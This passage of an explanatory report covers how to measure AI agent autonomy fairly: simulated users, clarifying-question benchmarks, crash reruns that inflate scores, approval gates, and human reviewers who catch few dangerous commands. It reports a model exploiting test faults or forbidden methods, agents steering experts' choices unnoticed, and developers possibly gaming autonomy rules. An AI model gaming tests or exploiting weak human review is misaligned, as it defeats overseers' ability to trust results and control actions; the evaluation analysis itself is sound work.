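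Careful design seems to help. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use apps on a person's behalf, reviewers found only 4 errors in 312 simulated replies, and changing the simulator's model made little difference to the scores. However, the reviewers judged whether a person would have replied similarly, not whether the replies disclosed as little as possible.

Simulated users are also easier to work with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that tests with simulated users misrepresent how difficulty affects success with real people, and that simulated users have demographic biases. An agent that does well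 with a simulated user may therefore need more help from real people than the test suggests.

The third option is a person on standby with a script. A person can recognise a legitimate question that nobody foresaw, but may be unavailable when it arrives, or may reveal too much out of sympathy with a struggling agent. Someone who has never seen the solution can't leak it. Different people will give the same facts in different ways. Wu and colleagues varied only the personality of a simulated user, and the agent's success rate changed by 22 percentage points on coding tasks and 63 points on bargaining tasks. Real people may differ less than these deliberately contrasting characters, but an evaluator can't assume they would all affect the agent's results in the same way.

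The best arrangement is probably an answer sheet plus a person who applies the test for a permissible answer when a question is not on the sheet. If the answer passes, it goes on the sheet for every agent, and the evaluator repeats any earlier runs in which an agent asked the same question and got no answer.

### How many failed tasks a person can rescue

HAS-Bench, which Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, measures how much an agent gains when a person takes part. Its 397 tasks cover retail, telecoms, airlines, coding, research and bargaining. The researchers adapted the tasks from two existing benchmarks and gave the human participants roles, private information and permissions. Four reviewers checked a sample of 79 tasks and passed 91 per cent of them.

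The benchmark defines five levels of human involvement, from A1 (the agent works alone) to A5 (a person drives the work and the agent assists). The main comparison is between A1 and A3 ("equal partnership"), where the person mostly responds when the agent asks for information, feedback or authorisation. GPT-4.1 played the person in these runs. The rescue rate is the share of the tasks an agent failed at A1 that it completed at A3.

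| Agent's model | Change in success rate (percentage points) | Average rescue rate | Highest rescue rate in a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +16.9 | 28.1% | 65.4% (research) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +13.7 | 22.5% | 42.9% (research) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.9 | 16.1% | 47.1% (coding) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.5 | 17.0% | 27.1% (retail) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.2 | 0.5% | 1.8% (coding) |

These models were all much weaker than the best ones available when the benchmark appeared, so their results are weak evidence about current agents. The results do show that an agent needs some ability of its own to benefit from a person's help. Llama 3.1 8B often involved the simulated person on coding tasks and still gained nothing.

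The rescue rate ignores the tasks that an agent fails only when a person takes part. With a person, DeepSeek-V3 solved 17 per cent of the tasks it had failed alone, yet its overall success rate rose by only 2.5 points. On the 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 5 alone and 3 with a person. It had failed 2 of those 3 alone, so with a person it must have failed 4 of the 5 it had solved alone. Wu and colleagues also ran each task only once per condition. To show that the person made the difference, an evaluator would need to rerun the failed tasks without a person and count how many succeed anyway.

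A rescue also does not show that a clarifying answer was enough, because A3 allows feedback and approvals as well. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1, Wu and colleagues allowed one kind of involvement at a time. On tasks where the person held missing facts, clarification alone rescued 48 per cent of failures, slightly more than the 44 per cent with all three kinds. On tasks that needed repeated checking of the agent's work, clarification rescued 14 per cent and feedback 31 per cent. Many of the rescues on tasks with missing facts make up for an incomplete task description. In the three customer-service domains, the customer always holds some of the key information, so an agent's failure without help is little evidence about its ability.

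At level A4, the simulated person also volunteered information at a fixed point. Across coding and research tasks, GPT-4.1 then solved 27 tasks that it had failed at A3, but failed 13 that it had previously solved. A language model that reviewed those 13 attributed the failures to information that came too early or distracted the agent. These failures are a reason for evaluators to answer only when asked.

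HAS-Bench also scores the agent's questions. A language model gives each one 2 points if it is specific and targets a critical gap, 1 if it is relevant but vague, and 0 if it is irrelevant or redundant. The Clarification Quality Score for a run with n questions is

CQS = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / 2n

where s is the number of points for each question. A run with questions worth 2, 2 and 1 scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

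If the agent asks nothing, the score is undefined and the run drops out of the average, so an agent isn't penalised for guessing silently. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on coding at A3 while solving only 52 per cent of the tasks. The score also does not measure whether the answer would give away part of the solution. For example, "Did the economists weight the responses by region?" would probably earn 2 points because it is specific and targets a critical gap.

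### Whether agents ask when they should

HiL-Bench does penalise silence. Its Ask-F1 score combines precision, the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80 per cent, its precision is 8 per cent and its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent.

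In the original tests of April 2026, models that solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks with full information solved only 4 to 24 per cent when information was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. GPT-5.3-Codex asked questions about 18 per cent of the gaps and usually guessed the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 49 per cent, but sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

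Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3. Most scores match a whole number of tasks out of 300, so they are presumably the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three runs. Opus 4.6 scored only 24 per cent in the paper, so the set-up has probably changed, but the best score on the leaderboard is about twice Opus 4.6's score there.

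Ambig-SWE measures separately whether agents ask questions and how well they use the answers. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues instructed agents to ask, success on the shortened reports was up to 74 per cent higher than without questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the performance it had with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. Without an explicit instruction, the models rarely asked. In a separate test, the models had to tell complete reports from incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 84 per cent, and the other models were much less accurate. In AppWorld-UL, some agents get a correct answer but then forget an earlier requirement or apply the answer to the wrong question.

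### Is asking a sign of dependence or competence?

Asking a question arguably shows that an agent depends on people. An agent that stops to ask for the survey year cannot finish unless somebody is available to reply, which matters to a company that wants to leave it running overnight.

But even a skilled agent can't work out a fact that only someone else knows. A human statistician would ask for the year too, and an employer would think less of one who guessed. Trinh and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on their tasks without asking has been lucky. They also rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for well-aimed questions, and it then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that asking well is a general skill.

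The competence view is more convincing for questions that pass the test for a permissible answer. Someone who knows nothing about statistics can say which survey year they want, so the answer adds no statistical skill to the agent's work. An agent that needs only such answers could do the whole analysis for someone who could do none of it. An agent that asks about the regional weighting, however, is relying on someone else to read the paper properly.

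Counting every question as dependence would also create bad incentives. Under a rule that restricts autonomous systems, a developer could make a capable agent look dependent by training it to ask for things it already knows or could easily find. A company that wanted to advertise autonomy could instead train its agent to guess. Evaluators can detect both by planting known gaps in the task description, as HiL-Bench does. Needless questions then lower the agent's precision, and guessing without asking lowers its recall.

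## Crashes, restarts and repairs to the test environment

If the server crashes halfway through a data analysis, there is no finished table to score. Recording a failure counts the machine's fault against the agent, but restarting gives the agent a second attempt. An evaluator may face this choice many times in one evaluation, and these decisions can change the score even though nobody gives the agent hints about the task.

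### METR's three classes of failure

METR set out the fullest early rules on this in March 2024, in guidelines for getting a test score that reflects a model's full abilities. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", since it had not yet carried out a complete evaluation with them. The guidelines divide failures into three classes:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, a bug in the agent's software cuts off the end of the instructions, so the agent never learns which table to reproduce.
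- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The agent might misunderstand a difficult statistical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix might do harm elsewhere. An agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help here and cause mistakes on other tasks.

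If a spurious failure occurs in the main test, METR lets the evaluator fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count, although the evaluator should already have tried to remove them on the practice tasks. The evaluator can either treat tradeoffs as spurious failures or work on the most important ones during practice and accept the rest.

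Some remedies give better evidence than others. A rerun shows what the agent does when the environment works, but it discards the first attempt and any mistakes in it. A patch keeps the first attempt, but it can do some of the agent's work, for instance if the technician replaces a damaged survey file with an already cleaned copy. Counting the run as a success is reasonable only if the agent had essentially finished the work. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of configuring software for deployment, one run ended with an API error, but the files it left behind got full marks when the evaluators replayed them. In contrast, if the server crashed while the agent was still reading the economics paper, evaluators would be guessing that it would have succeeded.

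METR's classes also separate general information from hints. A failure is spurious if the agent lacked general information, such as the current date or how its tools work, that the same text could supply for every task. It is real if the agent lacked a hint that only one task needs. An evaluator could therefore tell the agent today's date but not that the economists weighted the responses by region.

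METR is generous to the agent in classing some failures as spurious. These include submitting an answer without checking it when plenty of budget remains, which a reminder could fix, and refusing a task on ethical grounds, which a little training could remove. Discounting such failures makes sense for estimating what a system could do after modest modification, but it overstates what the agent does alone in the form that customers receive.

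An outside reviewer can check the classification by reading the transcripts. The reviewer confirms that every run counted as a failure has a summary of what went wrong, and that the evaluators had good reason to count it. For example, the evaluators may count a real failure if they tried to fix the problem on the practice tasks and could not.

METR also says that researchers should not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score, and it treats a significantly lower score afterwards as evidence of gaming. It says evaluators should change and rerun a task because of a suspicious success only if the code has a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task now find it significantly easier than the original testers did.

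These rules suit a test for dangerous capabilities, where a developer benefits from a low score. They do much less to stop a company from excusing real failures to make its agent look autonomous, because the reviewer examines only the failures that the evaluator counted. METR acknowledges that wrongly treating failures as spurious can lead to an overestimate of the agent's capabilities.

### Four things people call a restart

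The word "restart" covers four different acts, and only a relaunch with changed instructions necessarily gives the agent information.

| Type of restart | What happens | When it gives the agent information |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | Software starts the run again after an error | If files or error messages from the earlier attempt remain, or if the agent learns that its answer was wrong |
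| Human relaunch from the beginning | A person starts the same task again with the same instructions | If the person leaves useful files on the machine |
| Resumption from a saved state | The agent continues with its earlier messages and files | If somebody edits the saved material or adds a message |
| Relaunch with changed instructions | A person rewrites the task description or adds to it, then starts the run again | Always |

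An automatic retry gives the agent another chance, but it isn't an intervention because no person acts during the run. A test report can therefore truthfully list no interventions even when there were many retries.

A restart can also change the result without giving the agent any information. Suppose a technician watches the data analysis and restarts it whenever the agent seems to be on the wrong track. The agent learns nothing from the earlier attempts, but the technician's judgment has determined which attempt counts. Similarly, a person who returns the agent to a state just before it picked the wrong survey year has removed the mistake without telling the agent about it.

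Resuming after a server crash is different, because the agent would have continued from that point anyway. Inspect, an open-source framework for running AI evaluations, can do this automatically. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect restores the agent's messages, the files in chosen folders and a record of how much of its budget it has used. It does not restore running programs, so an agent that was halfway through a long calculation may have to start it again. This can make a resumed run harder than an uninterrupted one.

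If the instructions change, the evaluator can apply the same test that decides whether a clarifying answer is allowed. Adding "remember to read the footnotes" fails that test, even if the technician is relaunching the agent only because of a crash.

### How reruns raise the score of an unchanged agent

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 40. After grading, a researcher reads the 60 failures, finds that the server was slow for a few minutes in 15 of them, and excuses and reruns those 15. The agent succeeds at its usual rate of 40 per cent, which adds about 6 successes, so the reported score rises to 46 per cent even though the agent's ability has not changed.

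The score rises because the researcher looked for excuses only among the failures. Suppose the server was also slow in 10 of the 40 successful runs. Rerunning those as well would leave 30 of the original successes and add about 4 from these reruns and 6 from the others, or 40 in total. Without the extra reruns, the expected score is

p + e(1 − p)p

where p is the agent's true success rate and e is the share of failures that the evaluator excuses. In the example, p is 0.4 and e is 0.25, which gives 0.46. If the evaluator reran every failure once, the expected score would be 64 per cent.

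The other remedies also inflate the score. Dropping the 15 excused runs gives 40 successes in 85 runs, or 47 per cent, and counting those 15 as successes gives 55 per cent.

However, rerunning the 15 failures would be correct if the server had stopped only those runs, regardless of how well the agent was doing. The agent would then have succeeded in 40 of the 85 runs it could finish, so its true rate would be about 47 per cent, not 40. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the fault caused each failure, which is hard to judge fairly after seeing the score.

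An evaluator can avoid most of the bias by setting the rule for reruns before grading. For instance, the rule could allow a rerun only if the machine reports a crash before the agent submits an answer, and someone who can't see the scores could apply it. If a fault is found later, the evaluator repeats every affected run, including the successful ones.

METR had to repeat a whole evaluation in November 2025, after OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max being tested. Repeating the whole evaluation avoids selecting among individual runs. The warning came two days before METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report, so OpenAI was probably not reacting to the report's results.

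### When a rule fixed in advance still fails

Even a strict rule gives the wrong answer if crashes are more common in runs that are going badly. Suppose the agent would succeed in 40 per cent of its runs on a task if nothing crashed. The successful runs take two hours. The failing ones take six, because the agent gets lost and keeps trying. The server has a 10 per cent chance of crashing in any two-hour period, so it interrupts 10 per cent of the would-be successes and about 27 per cent of the would-be failures. The evaluator restarts every crashed run from the beginning until it finishes. Among the finished runs, the success rate is

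(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9³) ≈ 45 per cent

The score is 5 points too high, even though nobody has exercised any discretion. If the chance of a crash were 30 per cent in two hours, the score would be about 58 per cent. Crashes can also bias the score downwards. If the agent fails quickly because it gives up, and its successes take six hours, the 10 per cent crash rate lowers the score to about 35 per cent.

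Resuming from the last saved state removes much of this bias, because a failing run continues from where it was instead of starting over. This matters more as agents take on longer tasks, where crashes are more likely and each lost run wastes more work.

Discarding crashed runs may also remove the longest tasks from the results. METR faced a similar problem in June 2026, with runs that involved cheating rather than crashes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods so often that its time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated those runs. METR estimated 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several long tasks had no data left. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

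Some crashes are also the agent's own fault. If the agent loads the entire survey into memory and the machine runs out, an evaluator who reruns the test may be excusing a programming mistake. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, set a task's limits on time, memory and processors to at least 1.5 times what a known correct solution needs. If a task meets that standard and the agent still exhausts the memory, there is a good argument for recording a failure. The standard doesn't depend on any agent's score, so an evaluator can apply it before testing begins.

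### What evaluation software does after an error

Evaluation software settings determine the outcome of many of these cases before anyone reads a transcript. *Handling Errors*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, describes several ways to treat a run that ends in an error. The table lists these along with the options for sets of evaluations and for saved states.

| Setting in Inspect | Default | Effect on the result |
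|---|---|---|
| Tolerated errors | None, so the evaluation stops at the first error | If the evaluator allows some, the failed runs normally go unscored |
| Retries of an individual run | Off | A crashed run gets another attempt |
| Retries within a set of evaluations | Up to 10 | Inspect repeats unfinished work and keeps completed runs |
| Scoring after an error | Off | If on, Inspect scores whatever the agent had done once any retries have run out |
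| Saved states | Off | If on, a retry continues from the latest saved state instead of starting again |

Leaving crashed runs out of the score can change it noticeably. Suppose 10 of the 100 runs in the example crash, and all 10 would otherwise have failed. An evaluator who tolerates errors in up to 10 per cent of runs, and leaves those runs out, reports 40 successes out of 90, or 44 per cent. If the evaluator counts the crashed runs as failures, the score stays at 40 per cent.

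The institute warns that retries can cause the same bias as in the calculation above. A bug in the agent may appear only with certain kinds of input, so tasks with that input get more attempts than others. The institute advises evaluators to check afterwards whether the results of retried runs differ significantly from those of other runs. Retried tasks may be harder or easier than the rest, so a difference doesn't prove bias. Comparing retried and uninterrupted runs of the same task is a better check.

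Retries can also be hard to see in the results. Inspect records the errors that led it to retry an individual run. But the institute's *Eval Sets* explains that when Inspect repeats a failed evaluation as part of a set, it deletes the failed log files after a successful retry unless the evaluator turns this off. An evaluator who wants others to check the reruns has to keep those files.

The same refusal could lead to a rerun in one evaluation and count as a failure in another. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, an ethical refusal is a spurious failure that the evaluator should fix. Inspect, by default, does not treat a refusal as an error and scores whatever the agent produced.

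METR switched from its own software to Inspect in January 2026 and now runs evaluations through a system called Hawk. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* explains that a person can relaunch a crashed evaluation with one command. Runs with a saved state continue from it and the rest start over, so the agent may get a fresh attempt at some tasks but not others. Saving is off by default, and most agents did not yet support it when METR wrote the instructions.

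Hawk can also resume an evaluation with changed settings, mainly to repair a scoring program that crashed after the agent had finished, without repeating the agent's expensive work. METR lists the scoring program and the limits on time, tokens and cost among the settings that are safe to change, meaning that the software will still work. But raising the token limit for an agent that has run out of tokens would make its score hard to compare with that of an agent that had to stop at the original limit.

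Changing the software that runs the tests can affect scores even when nothing crashes. When METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old system and in Inspect, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old system. The time horizon of o3 was 94 minutes in the old system and 78 minutes in Inspect. On the newer set of tasks, it was 3 minutes longer in Inspect. METR attributes most of the changes in its January estimates to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software.

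### How often the environment is at fault

Recent audits suggest that environment faults cause only a small share of failures in most tests. *ProbeAgent* (2026) classified 940 failures of AI agents and attributed 3.1 per cent to the test software, while 95 per cent were substantive. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found broken tasks in 7 of them, or 4.7 per cent. One task asked for the battery level of a computer that did not report one. In another 16 runs, the agent had done what the task asked but the scoring program rejected the result, so those scores need correcting but the tests do not need to be rerun.

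The share of broken tasks among failures depends heavily on the setting. Five of the seven broken tasks came from AssistantBench, which uses the live web. Agents there ran into dead search engines and tests designed to keep out bots. These five tasks made up 22 per cent of the 23 AssistantBench failures that Dong and colleagues examined. The researchers found no broken tasks among 24 failures from WorkArena, which tests work in a business software system.

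These numbers give a rough check on how many failed runs an evaluator excuses. With 60 failures, a fault rate of 3 to 5 per cent would justify excusing two or three runs, and rerunning them at a 40 per cent success rate would add about one success. An evaluator that excuses 15 would need to show that its environment was unusually unreliable. The audits may understate how often crashes happen, because evaluators probably rerun many crashed runs before publishing. Dong and colleagues also looked only at failures, so they could not find faults that helped an agent pass.

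People and AI reviewers often disagree about what went wrong. In the same study, two language models labelled all 150 runs. They disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74, which then went to human reviewers. A rule that depends on the cause of each failure therefore needs clear categories and more than one reviewer.

METR reviewed failed runs in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation and identified seven problematic tasks. Some assumed that the agent had tools it lacked, and others were ambiguous. Excluding all seven raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main result and called the exclusion "a highly biased procedure", because it had investigated only failures. The horizon of the earlier GPT-5 also rose by about 28 per cent without those tasks, so excluding them hardly changed the comparison between the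 two models.

Faults are more common when counted by task instead of by failed run. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, although its creators had reviewed the tasks extensively before release. Some tasks had more than one defect. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the scoring. Twelve had stopped working properly because something outside them had changed, such as a software package or a website. Eight had environment problems such as too little memory or time.

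After the repairs, a typical agent that had scored 60 per cent would score about 64 or 65. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code software gained over 7 points more than the trend predicted and rose three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them mainly helped agents able to solve them. A faulty environment can therefore understate a strong agent's ability more than a weak one's, which is a reason for a regulator to insist on repairs even when they barely change the average score.

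Time limits are harder to classify. Even in the repaired version, more than half of the failed runs ended because the agent ran out of time. With a longer limit, a 20-point difference between GPT-5.4's scores in different agent software disappeared. The slower set-up had needed more time, but no help with the task. If an evaluator extends the limit, the timed-out runs should continue from where they stopped. The result is then roughly what a longer limit would have produced for every run, since the successful runs had already finished. Restarting the timed-out runs from the beginning would give the agent a second attempt at tasks it had failed.

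## Approval gates: when a person's yes counts as help

An approval gate deliberately stops an agent after it proposes an action and makes it wait until a person replies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. A long data analysis can therefore include dozens of stops. Each one leaves a human reply in the log, but the person may have contributed only a click.

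A person's yes always gives the agent permission, but it gives information only if the person would have refused a different proposal. An agent learns nothing about the analysis from a researcher who would have allowed any command. If the researcher reads every command and refuses those that would produce a wrong table, a yes also confirms that the proposed command won't produce one.

| Reply at the gate | In the data-analysis example | What it can add |
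|---|---|---|
| Yes to anything | The researcher clicks "allow" without reading | Permission only |
| Yes after checking | The researcher reads the code, finds it correct and allows it | Permission and confirmation |
| Standing yes | The researcher clicks "don't ask again" for a type of command | Permission for every later command of that type |
| No | The researcher refuses the download of a package | The knowledge that this route is closed |
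| No with a reason | The researcher refuses because the responses need weighting by region | A hint |
| Edit | The researcher adds the weights to the command and runs it | Part of the work itself |

A refusal can also do harm. If the researcher blocks a good statistics package, the agent may have to write the calculation itself and get it wrong.

### Three ways to score the same runs

Suppose the agent attempts the data analysis 20 times and stops at 12 gates in each run. The researcher gives a plain yes at 232 of the 240 gates and refuses or edits a command at the other 8, which fall in 6 of the runs. The agent succeeds in 11 of the 14 runs with only plain yeses and in 5 of the other 6, a total of 16 out of 20 (80 per cent).

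| Scoring rule | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Count every gate | 240 interventions, or 12 per run |
| Count only replies that change the next action | 8 interventions, or 0.4 per run |
| Replay with automatic approval and compare | Success falls from 80 to 65 per cent |

Counting every gate as help mostly measures how someone has configured the software. If the researcher switches off approvals for reading files, the count might fall from 12 per run to 5 while the agent does the same work. Counting this way also rewards developers for adding needless gates. The count is still useful for estimating how much of people's time an agent takes.

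Counting only the replies that change the agent's next action is easy, because the software can record both the action the agent proposed and the action it carried out. This count also makes more sense for an evaluator who allows each run a fixed number of interventions. But it misses a reply such as "yes, and read the footnotes before you finish", which changes a later action but not the next one. It also includes refusals that made no difference to the final table.

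The replay measures how the approvals affected the result. In the 14 runs with only plain yeses, software that approved everything would have given the same replies, so those results can stand. For each of the other 6, the evaluator restores the state saved just before the first refusal or edit, then approves the agent's original proposal and everything after it. If 2 of the 6 now succeed, together with 11 successes among the other 14, the success rate with automatic approval is 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent. If the required rate is 50 per cent, the agent appears to need nobody at the gates, but if it is 80 per cent, the agent may need someone. The difference comes from only three runs, so a real evaluation would need many more.

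This shortcut assumes that the agent treats a yes the same way whoever gives it. An agent that knows an expert is checking its commands might take more risks, or stop checking its own work. To rule that out, the evaluator would have to repeat every run after telling the agent at the start that approvals are automatic. Replays also need a test environment where a bad action does no damage, since nobody should automatically approve a command that might delete real patient records.

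The replay is the best of the three for a rule about autonomy because only it estimates the help needed. The count of changed actions is a good first filter. If it is zero and nobody added comments, a replay is unnecessary.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published study of what people do at approval gates. It covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code provided whole sessions, which showed when an agent stopped and when a user stepped in. Anthropic's public interface for developers provided a wider range of uses, but only as single tool calls, which are individual actions such as running a command or sending a message. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

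As users gained experience, they more often let Claude Code run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

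Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This seems plausible, but some of the change may come from people adjusting a default setting they disliked. People who find an agent useless are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group probably has a larger share of people whose work suits the agent.

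Given these two trends, the same agent could produce very different logs with different users. A beginner's log might show forty approvals and no interruptions, while an experienced user's might show no approvals and three interruptions. If an evaluator counted every approval as help, the agent would look far more dependent in the beginner's log, even though the three interruptions may have contributed much more to the result.

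Users also interrupt agents for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Many interruptions are therefore weak evidence of whether the agent could have finished.

Anthropic also reports that its staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less help, or the staff may have learned to give it better instructions and leave it alone. The log doesn't show which explanation is right, because it records only the help that staff gave.

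### How carefully people check

Approving almost every request is risky if people miss the rare dangerous command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence that they usually do. Users approved 97 per cent of requests to run individual commands or take similar actions, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

These rates limit how much a bare yes or no can tell the agent. If a person approves a share q of proposals, a reply carries at most this many bits on average:

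H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A reply to a plan (q = 0.61) can carry about 0.96 bits of information, about five times the 0.19 bits for a reply to a request for permission (q = 0.97), even before the person adds a reason. An evaluator with little time should read the replies to plans first.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which part of their behaviour was being studied. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

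Anthropic published these numbers to promote an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, a catch rate of 5 per cent late in a session makes it hard to treat a long list of approvals as evidence of supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents makes good oversight difficult, and that long use of automation weakens the skills oversight requires.

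The person's expertise also matters. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often divided up the task and examined the agent's output, but finished less. An agent's results when an expert approves its work may therefore poorly predict its results when a beginner does, so a test report should state who gave the approvals.

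Software now handles many of these requests. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. When the reviewer blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. An agent is a model together with its software, so the reviewer's refusals are part of the agent's behaviour and not interventions. The number of human approvals in Claude Code logs has probably fallen sharply since August because of this change, whether or not the models became more capable. An evaluator who compares logs from before and after it could mistake the effect of the new default for a gain in autonomy.

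### When experts follow a coin flip

Approving a command is a small intervention compared with choosing a method, and agents often leave the choice of method to people. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops. Only 11 per cent were to get approval or confirmation.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) introduces a randomised trial that tested who really makes such choices. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report it in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They recruited 50 professional analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment changed. Each analyst worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative, estimated the benefit of an advisory programme for farms, and recommended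 whether to expand or end it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices of method in the analysts' work, each with two defensible options. For example, the analysts could measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could count each farm equally or give larger producers more weight. A separate coin flip for each analyst and choice decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent was instructed to make an honest case for that option and not to falsify anything.

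A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have chosen it 50 per cent of the time. The analysts were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it (86 per cent against 14). If nobody picked an option merely to contradict the agent, the coin flip determined 72 per cent of the choices. In the other 28 per cent, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way. Half of those choices matched the coin flip by chance, which accounts for the other 14 points of the 86 per cent.

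The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference raised the chance of the matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four method choices predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations on their own, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. That analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 per cent figure.

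The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed this. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Evaluators who ask people afterwards how much they contributed will probably get unreliable answers.

Several features of the trial limit how far the result applies. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the agent was told to argue for one side, there was only one task, and its data were synthetic. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Analysts who know their subject well or have more at stake might resist the agent more.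 But the agent wasn't neutral without instructions either. In a check without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

The trial did not test approval gates. The analysts settled open questions in conversation with the agent, and the trial did not measure whether they would allow a harmful command. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake and the 86 per cent is not an error rate. Some of it may reflect indifference, because in 39 per cent of the choices the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

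For approvals, the trial mainly shows that a person's agreement is weak evidence of independent judgment, even when the person is a professional and the choice matters. But the analysts still had some influence, since they departed from the agent's preference in 14 per cent of choices. If those departures were independent, the chance of at least one across four choices would be about 45 per cent (1 − 0.86⁴). The real figure is probably lower, because some analysts always followed the agent, but automatic approval would still have changed the method in many of the analyses.

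To test whether an approver contributes anything beyond permission, evaluators can plant a fault, such as the wrong survey year, in a few proposals and record how often the approver objects.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

European courts and regulators already have to decide when a person's involvement in an automated decision is real. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows these decisions only in limited cases, for example with the person's explicit consent. It could apply to an agent that rejects loan applications, but not to one that reproduces a table.

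The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but would not disclose how it weighted the information. It argued that it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions.

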